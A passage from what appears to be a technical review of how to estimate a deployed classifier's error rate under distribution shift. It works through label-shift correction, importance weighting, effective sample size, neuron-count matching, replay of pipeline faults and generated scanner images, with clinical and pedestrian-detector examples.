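No single method can therefore estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Given the reference data and the unlabelled readings in the example, a method must return the same estimate whether the true error is 24% or 16%. This also applies to average thresholded confidence, a method from the same paper that estimates accuracy from how often the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts.

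### Recovering the new share of each answer

The calculation of $\pi$ extends to any number of possible answers. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola start from the confusion matrix, a table of how often each output and each correct answer occurred together in the reference data. They then look for a weight for each answer, the ratio of its current frequency to its old one, that reproduces the current frequencies of the model's outputs. With negatives first and positives second, the example becomes

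$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.30 \\ 0.70 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.05 \\ 0.15 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_{-} \\ w_{+} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The solution is $w_{-} \approx 0.467$ and $w_{+} = 1.8$. Multiplying the old shares of 60% and 40% by these weights gives 28% negatives and 72% positives, as before.

The method works even with an inaccurate model, as long as its pattern of errors is known. It requires label shift, reference examples of every answer that now occurs, and an invertible confusion matrix. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also gives invertibility as the condition for this approach. If the model responds to two answers in the same way, the matrix has no inverse, and the model's outputs can't be used to tell which of the two has become more common.

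A model that barely separates positives from negatives is nearly as bad. In the example, the calculation divides by 0.625, the difference between 87.5% and 25%, so an error of one percentage point in the share of high readings changes the estimated share of positives by 1.6 points. If the model gave high readings to 55% of positives and 45% of negatives, the same error would change the estimate by ten points.

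The calculation can sometimes show that label shift is the wrong assumption. If 95% of current readings were high, the formula would put the share of positives at 112%, which is impossible. With a large enough sample, the operator could then rule out label shift as the whole explanation. Covariate shift cannot be checked this way, because it is compatible with any mix of low and high readings.

### A failed join that resembles a change in behaviour

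Leest and colleagues measured the harm done by a wrong assumption, using a model that predicts which subscribers to a music streaming service will not renew (churn). They simulated two changes in real subscriber data. In the first, they over-sampled users who listened little, to imitate a change in behaviour. In the second, they set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero, to imitate a failed table join, where a database operation no longer matches users to their listening records. Recorded activity falls in both cases, but after the failed join people are listening as much as before.

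They then estimated the model's F1 score without current labels. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who actually leave with the share of leavers the model identifies. One estimate used importance weighting, which assumes covariate shift and gives reference cases more weight if similar cases have become more common. The other used optimal transport, which matches current cases to reference cases and carries over the reference labels, assuming that only the recorded inputs have changed. The table gives each estimate's average absolute error over 30 random draws, along with the error from assuming that the score had not changed.

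| What changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Failed table join | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method was accurate for the change it assumes, but for the other change it was worse than using no method. After the failed join, many users with a recorded activity of zero were still active and likely to renew. Importance weighting treated them like the truly inactive users in the reference data, who left more often. After the behaviour change, optimal transport made the opposite mistake and treated a real loss of interest as a recording fault.

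When both changes occurred, the operator would have done best to assume that neither had. This is probably luck rather than a reason to ignore shifts, since the two changes may have pushed the score in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

### Choosing an assumption

An operator can often tell a failed join from a change in behaviour by checking the pipeline's records. Leest and colleagues suggest recording whether each join succeeded, how old the stored activity data were when the model used them, and which software version calculated each input. Many data tools already keep this information.

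These records cover only the pipeline. In a twelve-week demonstration with five simulated faults, Leest and colleagues used them to estimate the churn model's performance. Their estimates were more accurate on average than those from importance weighting, but missed a sharp drop in week 8. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, in a week when the churn rate nearly doubled from the week before, but they did not establish its cause. Clean pipeline records therefore do not show that customer behaviour is unchanged.

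When the change is in the world and not in the pipeline, the direction of causation helps in choosing between covariate shift and label shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the input causes the answer. This would be the case if the reading in the worked example were blood pressure and the answer were whether the patient later has a stroke. A clinic may start to see more patients with high blood pressure while the risk at each pressure stays the same, which makes the estimate of 24% more plausible. If the reading is instead a substance in the blood that rises because of an infection, the answer causes the input. In an outbreak, as in the earlier pneumonia example, label shift is then the better assumption, so 16% is more plausible.

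Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, test whether an image causes its label by asking if digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Radiologists outline a brain tumour by looking at the scan, so editing the scan would change the outline, and the image causes the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, because the disease causes both the result and the lesion's appearance. But if the label for the same photograph is a dermatologist's visual verdict of "benign" or "suspicious", the image causes the label. The operator therefore has to know how people produced the labels. This can be hard to determine for labels taken from radiology reports, because the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests.

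The direction of causation suggests which relation will stay the same but does not guarantee it. Castro and colleagues note that patients have a biopsy only if the visual examination raises suspicion. If dermatologists begin to refer lesions that look less suspicious, the benign lesions in the data will look different, and the label-shift assumption will fail even though disease still causes appearance.

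An operator who knows the particular workplace can identify such changes, for example by finding out whether the hospital replaced a scanner or adopted new guidelines during the period in question. Besides changes in disease frequency and diagnostic criteria, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists different scanners and patient populations, which can change how a disease looks and so violate the label shift assumption. Several of these changes can occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a tumour model developed on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients and then used with ordinary hospital scanners, where the image quality and the mix of tumour types differ.

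#### What the inputs themselves can add

Unlabelled images can help separate some of these causes. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) first test whether the current images or the model's outputs differ from the reference data. If so, they estimate the new disease frequency, resample the reference images to match it, and compare the image features again. If the difference disappears, they attribute the shift to disease frequency. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the model's outputs indicates whether disease frequency has changed as well.

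Looking only at a model's outputs is not enough to reliably detect changes in its inputs. With 250 mammography exams, comparing outputs detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners. Comparing image features detected at least 80%, except when the network that extracted the features was untrained.

This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the method assumes that the shift belongs to one of its categories and that a change in the images leaves traces that a change in disease frequency could not. Scans often contain such traces, but the worked example has none. Resampling the reference data to 72% positives makes exactly 70% of readings high, so the method would attribute the shift to disease frequency even if the true cause were covariate shift. Comparing images also cannot reveal a revised diagnostic criterion that changes only the labels. Roschewitz and colleagues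 warn that applying a label-shift correction to a covariate shift may make a model's probabilities much less reliable.

#### Calculating the error under several assumptions

If the evidence does not settle the matter, the operator can calculate the error rate under each plausible assumption. The assumptions differ in what determines the ratio between the current and old frequency of an input and answer together:

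$$\frac{p_{\text{now}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)} = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{covariate shift} \\ h(y) & \text{label shift} \\ g(x)\,h(y) & \text{factorizable joint shift.} \end{cases}$$

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that other researchers have criticised covariate shift and label shift as insufficient for common tasks. Factorizable joint shift includes both as special cases, but this generality makes the error estimate less exact. In the worked example, it allows any error rate from 16% to just under 70%. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) describes another compromise, sparse joint shift, which allows the label and a few inputs to change together, provided that the other inputs keep their old relation to them.

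If the safety claim holds under every plausible assumption, the operator does not need to choose between them. With a limit of 25%, both 24% and 16% would pass, the first only narrowly. With a limit of 20%, the result depends on which assumption is used, and a few labels may help more than further analysis. Among 50 labelled current cases with low readings, the expected number of positives would be about five under covariate shift and 15 under label shift.

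### Whether real shifts are milder than the worst case

The impossibility result allows the relation between inputs and answers to change in any way. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, object that nobody chooses real shifts to make a particular model fail. They point out that accuracy in the worst case would be 0%. They argue that the true relation is usually fairly simple, and that an operator should worry mainly about simple relations that also fit the reference data.

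To find the most damaging of these, they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on the reference data and disagree with it as often as possible on the operational data. Apart from an allowance for sample size, their upper limit is

$$\text{current error} \le \text{reference error} + (\text{disagreement now} - \text{disagreement on reference data}).$$

In the worked example, the best critic classifies everyone as negative. It disagrees with the model on every high reading, which is 50% of the reference cases and 70% of current ones, so the limit is 20% + 20% = 40%. This is well below 100% and covers both earlier estimates, but it can't show that the error is below 20%. Both original explanations are also mild by this standard, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the safety claim.

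The limit is valid only if the true relation raises the model's error by no more than the critic's estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tested the limit on 11 image collections. For models trained without a technique that makes old and new data look alike, it held in 99% or 100% of cases, depending on the version. With that technique, one version of the limit held in only 75% of cases.

The same experiments show why an operator should not assume that a shift is mild. Four earlier methods for estimating accuracy were off by only 7 to 11 percentage points on average, but they underestimated the true error in 70% to 88% of cases. A method equally likely to err in either direction would have underestimated it in about half. Rosenfeld and Garg also point out that anyone who relies on a method because it worked on past shifts is assuming that the next shift will meet the same unstated conditions.

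Their own limit has since done less well. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments and showed that, with more than two possible answers, the original training procedure can fail to find the most damaging critic, which makes the resulting limit too low. Their improved procedure found a critic at least as damaging in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. But when they permitted a small failure rate, the limits from both procedures failed more often than that.

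All this evidence comes from images, where the relation between input and answer is unusually stable because people label different images consistently. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) observes that changes in this relation are common in tabular data, such as records of income or health insurance, because important variables are missing. For example, two loan applicants with identical records may differ in job security, so a recession can change how often such applicants default without changing their records. Amoukou and colleagues also work with tabular data, but they assume that some model would perform well both before and after the shift. If none would, they write, no reweighting method can be expected to give an accurate estimate, and checking whether such a model exists requires current labels.

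Even with images, good performance on the reference data may not mean good performance after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) compared models on coloured handwritten digits and on satellite images. When few training labels were wrong, models that did better before the shift also did better after it. When many were wrong, the models that did best before the shift tended to do worst after it. On the satellite images, this reversal disappeared when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

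## Making the old test set resemble current operation

Under covariate shift, the labels in an old test set are still correct, and only its mix of inputs is out of date. An operator with good reason to assume this can correct the mix by weighting some test cases more heavily or deleting some. If the inputs themselves have changed in a known way, for example because a hospital bought a new scanner, the operator can also alter the test inputs to match.

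### Weighting the test cases

*Importance weighting* multiplies each test case by its *density ratio*, which is how much more common that kind of input is in operation than in the reference data:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{now}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

In the day and night example, day images made up 90% of the test set and now make up 50% of operation, so each has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. Night images have gone from 10% to 50% and have a weight of 5. The operator adds up the weights of the images that the detector got wrong, nine by day and eight at night, and divides by the number of test images:

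$$\frac{9 \times 0.556 + 8 \times 5}{1000} = 4.5\%.$$

This matches the true rate and needs no new labels. To see why it works, write $e(x)$ for the model's error rate on input $x$. Then

$$\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,w(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{now}}(x)\,e(x),$$

and the right-hand side is the current error rate, provided that $e(x)$ has not changed. For an indicator such as recall, the operator weights both the pedestrians found and the pedestrians present. Under label shift, the weights belong to the correct answers instead of the inputs.

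If there are only two kinds of image, the operator can find the weights by counting. Real images differ in many ways at once, so operators often train a second classifier to tell reference inputs from operational ones. Training it doesn't require the correct answers for those inputs, because the operator already knows which collection each one came from.

Suppose the operator adds 2,000 unlabelled operational images, half of them from the night, to the 1,000 test images. The combined collection has 1,900 day images, of which 1,000 are operational, and 1,100 night images, of which 1,000 are operational. A good classifier therefore gives a day image a 52.6% probability of being operational and a night image 90.9%. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the step from this probability, $s(x)$, to the density ratio:

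$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{now}}} \cdot \frac{s(x)}{1 - s(x)}.$$

For a night image this gives 0.5 × 0.909/0.091, which is again 5, and for a day image it gives 0.556. The factor of 0.5 corrects for having twice as many operational images as test images.

The paper calculates weights only for reference cases that the classifier did not train on. A classifier that had memorised the test images would give them all a probability near zero of being operational, whatever they showed. The probabilities also have to be accurate, because the formula magnifies errors near 100%. If the classifier gave night images a probability of 95% instead of 90.9%, their weight would rise from 5 to 9.5. The estimated error rate would then be 5.6%, even after the operator rescaled the weights to average 1.

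### How much information the weighted test set carries

The weighted estimate depends mostly on 100 night images, so it is less certain than an ordinary estimate from 1,000 images. Statisticians express the loss as an *effective sample size*, the number of cases drawn directly from current operation that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.556^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360.$$

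$n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the full number of cases when all weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one case has nearly all the weight.

This formula is only an approximation, and *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that it is often a poor one. The exact definition compares the variance of an estimate from weighted cases with the variance of an estimate from cases drawn directly from current operation. Both variances depend on the quantity being estimated, but the formula uses only the weights. In the day and night example, the detector errs most often on the heavily weighted images. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. An ordinary sample of about 230 current images would give the same standard error, so the formula's figure of 360 is too optimistic.

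Elvira and colleagues suggest a version of the formula that multiplies each weight by the size of the quantity being averaged. For an error rate, this leaves only the cases that the model got wrong:

$$\frac{(9 \times 0.556 + 8 \times 5)^2}{9 \times 0.556^2 + 8 \times 5^2} \approx 10.$$

The 4.5% estimate is about as well supported as one based on ten equally weighted errors. For a safety claim, ten is a more useful number than 360, and it explains why the range given earlier for the true rate is so wide, roughly 2% to 8%.

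Rare failures cause the same difficulty without any shift. If 10,000 test cases contain one failure and every weight is 1, the usual formula gives an effective sample size of 10,000, but one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well. The formula also never gives a value below 1, so it cannot show that a weighted estimate has infinite variance. When Elvira and colleagues applied it to two bell-shaped distributions with different averages, it overstated the true effective sample size, and the overstatement grew as the averages moved apart.

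Operators often cap the largest weights to reduce the variance of the estimate. Leest and colleagues, for example, used a cap of 5. However, a cap also biases the estimate towards the old test set's mix of conditions. In the day and night example, capping the weights at 3 and then dividing by the total weight lowers the estimate from 4.5% to 3.6%. If the conditions that were rare in the test set are also the difficult ones, a cap makes the model look safer than it is.

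### Inputs that the test set lacks

Weights cannot make up for a kind of input that is missing from the test set. Suppose the developers tested the detector on 1,000 day images and no night images, and counted ten errors. When half of operation moves to the night, every test image receives a weight of 0.5. Dividing by the total weight still gives an estimate of 1%, although the true rate is 4.5%. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mandoline* that such inputs never enter the weighted sum, so even perfect weights give the wrong answer. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) gives the same warning for clinical models and extends it to groups of patients with too few examples in the labelled data.

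The operator can sometimes detect the gap from the total weight. The total should be close to the number of test images, but here it is 500 instead of 1,000 because half of the operational images have no counterpart in the test set. Dividing the weights by their total, which is common practice, hides this discrepancy. The operator should check the total before dividing, and also look at the operational images that the classifier is almost certain are not from the test set.

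A classifier may also separate the two collections by a feature that doesn't affect the detector's performance. Suppose a camera update adds a faint pattern to every operational image, and only the last ten test images have it. The pattern makes no difference to the detector, but the classifier can use it to tell the collections apart almost perfectly, so nearly all the weight goes to those ten images. In an artificial test, Chen and colleagues gave every operational case a feature that was rare in the reference data and irrelevant to performance. When the feature was rare enough, classifier-based weighting estimated performance less accurately than the unweighted score did.

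Their remedy is to have people name the properties they think have changed, such as "blurred" or "mentions a woman", and to calculate weights from those properties alone. The weights then vary less, and irrelevant differences no longer affect them. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of three estimates of accuracy. The last row gives the error for the worst of eight language models.

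| What changed | No weighting | Weighting with a classifier | Weighting on named properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photographs rose from 1% to 30% | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments mentioned different groups of people | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs came from a wider range of texts | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| The same, for the worst model | 15.6 | 17.9 | 5.9 |

The first two tests favour the use of named properties, because Chen and colleagues created the change by altering the shares of those properties, but the classifier still did better on the comments. The third test is closer to what an operator faces, since nobody could list everything that differed between the two collections of sentence pairs. The named properties in that test were the model's answer and how uncertain it was, and even the better method was wrong by nearly six points for one model.

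Leaving out an important property can cause a large error in the estimate. In another experiment with sentence pairs, weighting on a single property gave an error of 16.9 points. Adding further properties reduced this to 5.9, and including the classifier's own weights as one more property reduced it to 0.6. Chen and colleagues could measure the improvement because they had the correct answers for the new collection. An operator without labels who stopped after the first property would not know how far off the estimate was.

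A network can also learn which properties to keep. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, compress each input into a short summary that retains what predicts the correct answer, and calculate density ratios for the summaries. They give an upper bound on the resulting error, in which the part due to estimating the ratios shrinks with the number of cases $m$ roughly as

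$$m^{-\beta/(2\beta + p)},$$

where $p$ is the number of input values and $\beta$ measures how smooth the ratio is. With a summary of $d$ values, $d$ replaces $p$. If $\beta$ is 2, halving this part of the bound takes about 23 times as many cases with a summary of five values, but about 4,500 trillion times as many with 100 raw input values. Real data are usually kinder than an upper bound, but the comparison shows why weighting on raw images is so difficult.

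Jiao and colleagues use the weights to train a new model, and a summary that suits training may not suit evaluation. Darkness doesn't help predict whether a pedestrian is present, so a summary that keeps only what predicts the correct answer could discard it. But the old detector misses more pedestrians in the dark, so a summary used to re-evaluate it has to keep whatever affects the detector's errors.

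### Weighting by operational profile

Engineers who assess ordinary software also weight test results by expected use. They call the description of that use an *operational profile*. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the probability that a model misclassifies a random input is

$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i,$$

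where $\text{Op}_i$ is the share of operation that falls into a small region, or cell, of the input space, and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate in that cell. This is the weighted average over kinds of input from the first section, with very small kinds. If use changes, the operator can re-estimate the shares from unlabelled data and keep the error rates.

Dong and colleagues make the cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer, so one labelled case gives the answer for its whole cell. They measure the error rate by running the model on random points around that case. In an example with two input values, they divide a square into 62,500 cells. Ten input values at the same resolution would require about $10^{24}$ cells, so for images they use a compressed representation instead of the pixels.

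Most cells contain no labelled case. Dong and colleagues assign such a cell the answer that the model gives most often there. If a model mistakes a red light for green throughout one of these cells, the rule gives that cell an error rate of zero. They acknowledge that the rule assumes the model does better than chance in every cell, but that assumption is hard to defend for a new kind of input. They are more cautious about cells that contain conflicting labels, and set the error rate there to 100%.

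The method also propagates uncertainty from the cells to the total. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an estimate and $\mathbb{V}$ for its variance, and assuming that all the estimates are independent,

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda] = \sum_i \left(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\text{Op}_i] + \mathbb{E}[\text{Op}_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i] + \mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\text{Op}_i]\right).$$

The first term is large for cells where the model often fails and the operator is unsure how often those cells occur. In the day and night example, if the operator knows only that night driving is between 40% and 60% of the total, that uncertainty alone means the estimate could be anywhere from 3.8% to 5.2%.

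### Deleting test cases to match a record of neuron activity

A classifier that compares reference and operational images needs the operational images, or at least a record for each one. Cheng and colleagues replace the images with summaries of network activity, but these are only counts, so they are not enough for such a classifier.

The pedestrian detector is a neural network, and each of its neurons produces a number for every image. The engineers choose some neurons, usually near the output, and divide each one's range of possible values into bins of equal width. For each image, the device finds the bin that each chosen neuron's value falls into and adds one to that bin's count. It can then discard the image. With 20 neurons and 50 bins each, the device keeps 1,000 counts, however many images it processes.

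The engineers have to fix the bins before deployment, without knowing what values will occur. Cheng and colleagues set them using *interval propagation*, which calculates lower and upper limits on each neuron's value for any permitted input. For example, a neuron might compute $2a - 3b$, where $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, and replace negative results with zero. The sum lies between −3 and 2, so the neuron's value lies between 0 and 2. Those limits become the input range for the next layer. The calculation is fast because it passes through the network only once. It guarantees that no value falls outside the bins, but the range can be much too wide, because the extreme values of different neurons may never occur together. Many bins may then stay empty while the real values fall into a few.

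At the end of a period, the operator compares the counts with those from the test set. The two are *ε-portion similar* if, for every neuron $i$ and bin $j$,

$$\left|\frac{c^{\text{now}}_{ij}}{n_{\text{now}}} - \frac{c^{\text{test}}_{ij}}{n_{\text{test}}}\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the count in the bin and $n$ the number of images. With ε = 0.01, no bin's share may differ by more than one percentage point. Cheng and colleagues also define a measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing distributions. It contains a logarithm, which does not fit the optimisation method they use, and it breaks down if a bin contains test images but no operational ones.

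If the counts are not similar, the operator deletes test images until they are, and measures the error rate on the rest. With one neuron this is easy, since the operator can simply delete images from bins that are too full. With several, deleting an image to correct one neuron's counts may spoil another's. Cheng and colleagues therefore use an *integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each test image $r$ has a variable $b_r$ that is 1 if the operator deletes the image and 0 otherwise. A solver finds

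$$\min \sum_r b_r \quad\text{subject to}\quad \left|\frac{c^{\text{now}}_{ij}}{n_{\text{now}}} - \frac{c^{\text{test}}_{ij} - \sum_{r \text{ in bin } j} b_r}{n_{\text{test}} - \sum_r b_r}\right| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i, j.$$

Multiplying each condition by the number of remaining images removes the fraction and leaves linear inequalities, which standard solvers can handle.

Suppose that one neuron in the detector responds only to darkness, with one bin for day and one for night. Half of operation is at night, so with ε = 0.01 the night share of the reduced test set must be at least 49%. The solver keeps all 100 night images and 104 of the 900 day images, 204 in total. If it chooses the day images at random, about one of the nine day errors remains. Together with the eight night errors, this gives an estimate of about 9/204, or 4.4%.

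Deletion discards 796 correctly labelled images but reduces precision only slightly here. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points with either deletion or weighting, because both estimates depend on the same 100 night images.

A bigger problem is that many different sets of 204 images satisfy the conditions equally well. The solver could keep none of the nine day errors, giving an estimate of 3.9%, or all of them, giving 8.3%. Using more neurons would reduce the number of possible sets but might still leave more than one. The operator could make the estimate depend less on which set the solver picks by running it several times in random order and averaging the results.

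The tolerance also allows the reduced test set to omit rare conditions. If fog puts a neuron into a particular bin in 0.8% of operational images, a reduced test set with no foggy images still passes at ε = 0.01. If that bin instead contains 5% of operational images and no test images, no deletion can meet the tolerance. The solver then finds no solution, which shows the operator that the test set is inadequate.

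#### The experiment with handwritten digits

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built a test set in which the digits 7, 8 and 9 each made up about 20% of the images, and a set of 5,300 "operational" images in which these digits were much rarer. They monitored 20 neurons near the output, with ε = 0.01, and let the solver delete up to 20,000 test images. The solver usually found a solution in under 15 minutes on a laptop. In most runs, deleting the images brought the test set's digit frequencies closer to those in the operational set.

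This shows that the optimisation is practical at that size, but it is weak evidence for the safety estimate. The experiment changed how often each digit occurred, and neurons near the output mainly respond to which digit is present, so matching those neurons' counts should bring the digit frequencies closer. A change in lighting or camera angle would be a harder test, because those neurons may hardly respond to it even when it causes more errors. Cheng and colleagues also report only how close the digit frequencies were, not how far the estimated error rate was from the true one, which a safety case needs.

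Another weakness is that the method matches each neuron's counts separately. Suppose one neuron responds to darkness and another to rain. The detector errs on 1% of dry day images, 2% of wet day images, 2% of dry night images and 15% of wet night images. All four combinations are equally common in the test set, so the overall error rate is 5%. In operation it now rains every night and never by day, so the true error rate is 8%. Half the images are still dark and half are still wet, so both neurons' counts match the test set exactly. The solver therefore deletes nothing, and the estimate stays at 5%.

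The device could detect this by counting combinations of values for pairs of neurons, but 20 neurons form 190 pairs, and with 50 bins per neuron that would take 475,000 counts. Larger groups would soon need more counts than there are images. Keeping the neuron values for each image would also preserve the combinations and would let the operator train a classifier and calculate weights, but it would give up part of the method's privacy advantage. With counts alone, no image or record of an individual moment has to leave the car. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this could address privacy concerns, which matter for cameras that film people in the street.

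They also name the size of the problem as a limitation, because each removable image adds a variable to the integer program. A close later relative by Amoukou and colleagues avoids this by weighting the test cases instead of deleting them. For tabular data, it divides each input column, and the model's output, into ten bins and finds the weights that reproduce the current share of each bin while staying as close as possible to equal. The weight of case $i$ is

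$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{\xi \cdot \Phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\xi \cdot \Phi(x_j)}},$$

where $\Phi(x_i)$ records the bins that the case falls into, and $\xi$ has one number per bin. The solver has to find only $\xi$, so the size of the problem depends on the number of bins and not on the number of test cases. There is also exactly one solution. In the day and night example it gives every day image the same weight, so the estimate no longer depends on which day images a solver happens to keep.

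The only data this calculation needs from current operation is the share of cases in each bin. So in principle, a device could keep Cheng and colleagues' counts and an operator could calculate the weights from them, though Amoukou and colleagues did not design the method for images. Amoukou and colleagues report estimates 30% to 70% better than those of earlier methods.

Weighting by bins still does not guarantee that combinations match, but it is better than weighting by averages. In an example from the paper, half of current values are −2 and half are 2, and a test set with values of −1 and 1 has the same average but none of the same values. If no weights can reproduce the current shares, Amoukou and colleagues use the closest shares the test set can reach. This can leave an unreported gap, so the operator has to check how far those shares are from the current ones.

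### Replaying a known fault on labelled data

Some changes produce inputs that the test set could never have contained, such as the records that showed no activity for active listeners after the failed table join. Weighting gave poor estimates in that case.

Leest and colleagues reproduce the fault in the labelled data instead. Suppose the pipeline's records show that age is missing for 60% of current users and that the pipeline fills the gap with 33. The operator deletes age from 60% of the labelled reference records, fills in 33, runs the model on the altered records and compares its outputs with the known answers. The known answers remain correct because a person's decision to renew does not depend on whether a database has recorded their age.

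They describe similar steps for five other faults. If a whole joined table is missing, the operator removes all its columns together. If the activity figures are a week old, the operator replaces those in the reference data with figures that were a week old at the time. If a live data stream is late, the operator recalculates the totals without the most recent events. The other two faults are a changed conversion, such as a new way of mapping payment methods to payment types, and a software update that affects several columns at once. For these, the operator learns the new conversion from current records that contain both the source value and the result.

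The users may have changed at the same time, so the method then weights the altered records to match the current population. It calculates the weights only from columns that the fault did not affect, or from current records where the join succeeded. Otherwise the weights would adjust for the fault as if it were a change in the users.

The next table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when missing-data faults and a change in population occurred together.

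| Data | No correction | Weighting only | Replay only | Replay and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark tasks with tabular data | 3.38 | 2.55 | 2.69 | 1.70 |
| Subscription renewals | 13.45 | 4.87 | 12.32 | 2.95 |
| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 5.60 | 1.46 |

Combining weighting and replay gave the most accurate estimate in each row. For renewals and loans, most of the improvement came from weighting, so the change in population mattered more than the missing data. For predictions of trip length, where the faults were changed conversions, most of the improvement came from replay. Weighting alone reduced the error in the estimated performance only from 0.131 to 0.128 on a logarithmic scale, while weighting and replay together reduced it to 0.014.

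The combination was not always the most accurate method. For loan defaults with missing data, making no correction gave the best estimate of the F1 score, with an error of 2.9 points against 3.4 for the combination. The conditions were also favourable, because Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and, in these experiments, assumed that the operator had identified every one. When they combined four faults and left some unidentified, the error grew with the number unidentified, but the method remained useful.

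An operator can learn the effect of repairing a fault by running the same test without it. In the twelve-week demonstration with the streaming service, the table join failed for many users in week 6, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model. Correcting the payment types would have helped most. In week 12, updating the old activity figures would have lowered the F1 score. An alarm based on the size of a data fault would have directed the engineers to the wrong repair.

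### Generating images from another scanner

A new scanner changes an image in ways that no pipeline record describes. Developers often imitate such changes by making test images brighter, sharper or more blurred. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead trained a generative model to produce the image another scanner might have taken of the same patient (*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, 2026). The model first compresses an X-ray into variables that describe the patient's anatomy and the rest of the image. It then changes the recorded scanner type and rebuilds the image from the same variables. The patient's diagnosis should stay the same, so the old label remains usable.

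Stammel and colleagues tested this with classifiers that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Each classifier was trained on images from one type of scanner, and they compared its change in performance on generated images with its change on real images from the other type. They measured performance by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model ranks patients with pneumonia above the others. They repeated the comparison for differences in patients' recorded sex, for scanner and sex together, and for mammograms, where the models classified breast density. The table shows the correlation between the changes on generated and real images, and how often both went in the same direction.

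| Change | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | 83% |
| Both | 0.95 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | 96% |

Sharpening, the best of the simple alterations for the X-ray scanner, had a correlation of only 0.30. Simple alterations also underestimated the harm of moving to one scanner and failed to show that performance improved on the other.

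The high correlation for X-ray scanners partly reflects this difference between the two scanners. Stammel and colleagues also report a Kendall's tau rank correlation of 0.49. With nine classifiers per scanner, a method that told the two scanners apart but ranked the classifiers for each scanner at random would score about 0.53. The generated images therefore predicted which move would harm performance, but there is little sign that they predicted which classifier's performance would drop most.

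For a safety threshold, the size of the change matters as well as its direction. On one X-ray scanner, the change predicted from the generated images had an average error of 0.017, compared with at least 0.041 for the simple alterations. On the other, blurring was about as accurate as the generated images, with an error of 0.031 compared with 0.032. For one of the three mammography scanners, predictions from the generated images underestimated the loss and were hardly better than those from the best simple alteration. Stammel and colleagues therefore present the method as a stress test, not an exact prediction of performance in use.

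The generator has to be trained on images from the new scanner, which need a record of the scanner type but no diagnoses. A hospital could therefore use the method only after the scanner has been running for a while, but would not have to wait for enough confirmed diagnoses. Stammel and colleagues matched the real comparison groups so that pneumonia was equally common in both. If the new scanner serves a different clinic, where pneumonia is more or less common, the hospital would have to correct for that separately.

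## Estimating the error rate from the model's own outputs

Most classifiers output a probability with each answer, and an operator can estimate the model's current accuracy from these probabilities alone. Suppose a model classifies three patients as positive, with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%. If the probabilities are right, we should expect 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 of the three answers to be correct, which is an accuracy of 77%. This estimate is called *average confidence*. For $n$ inputs it is

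$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j\, p_j(x_i),$$

where $p_j(x_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $j$ for input $x_i$. The estimated error rate is $1 - \hat A$.

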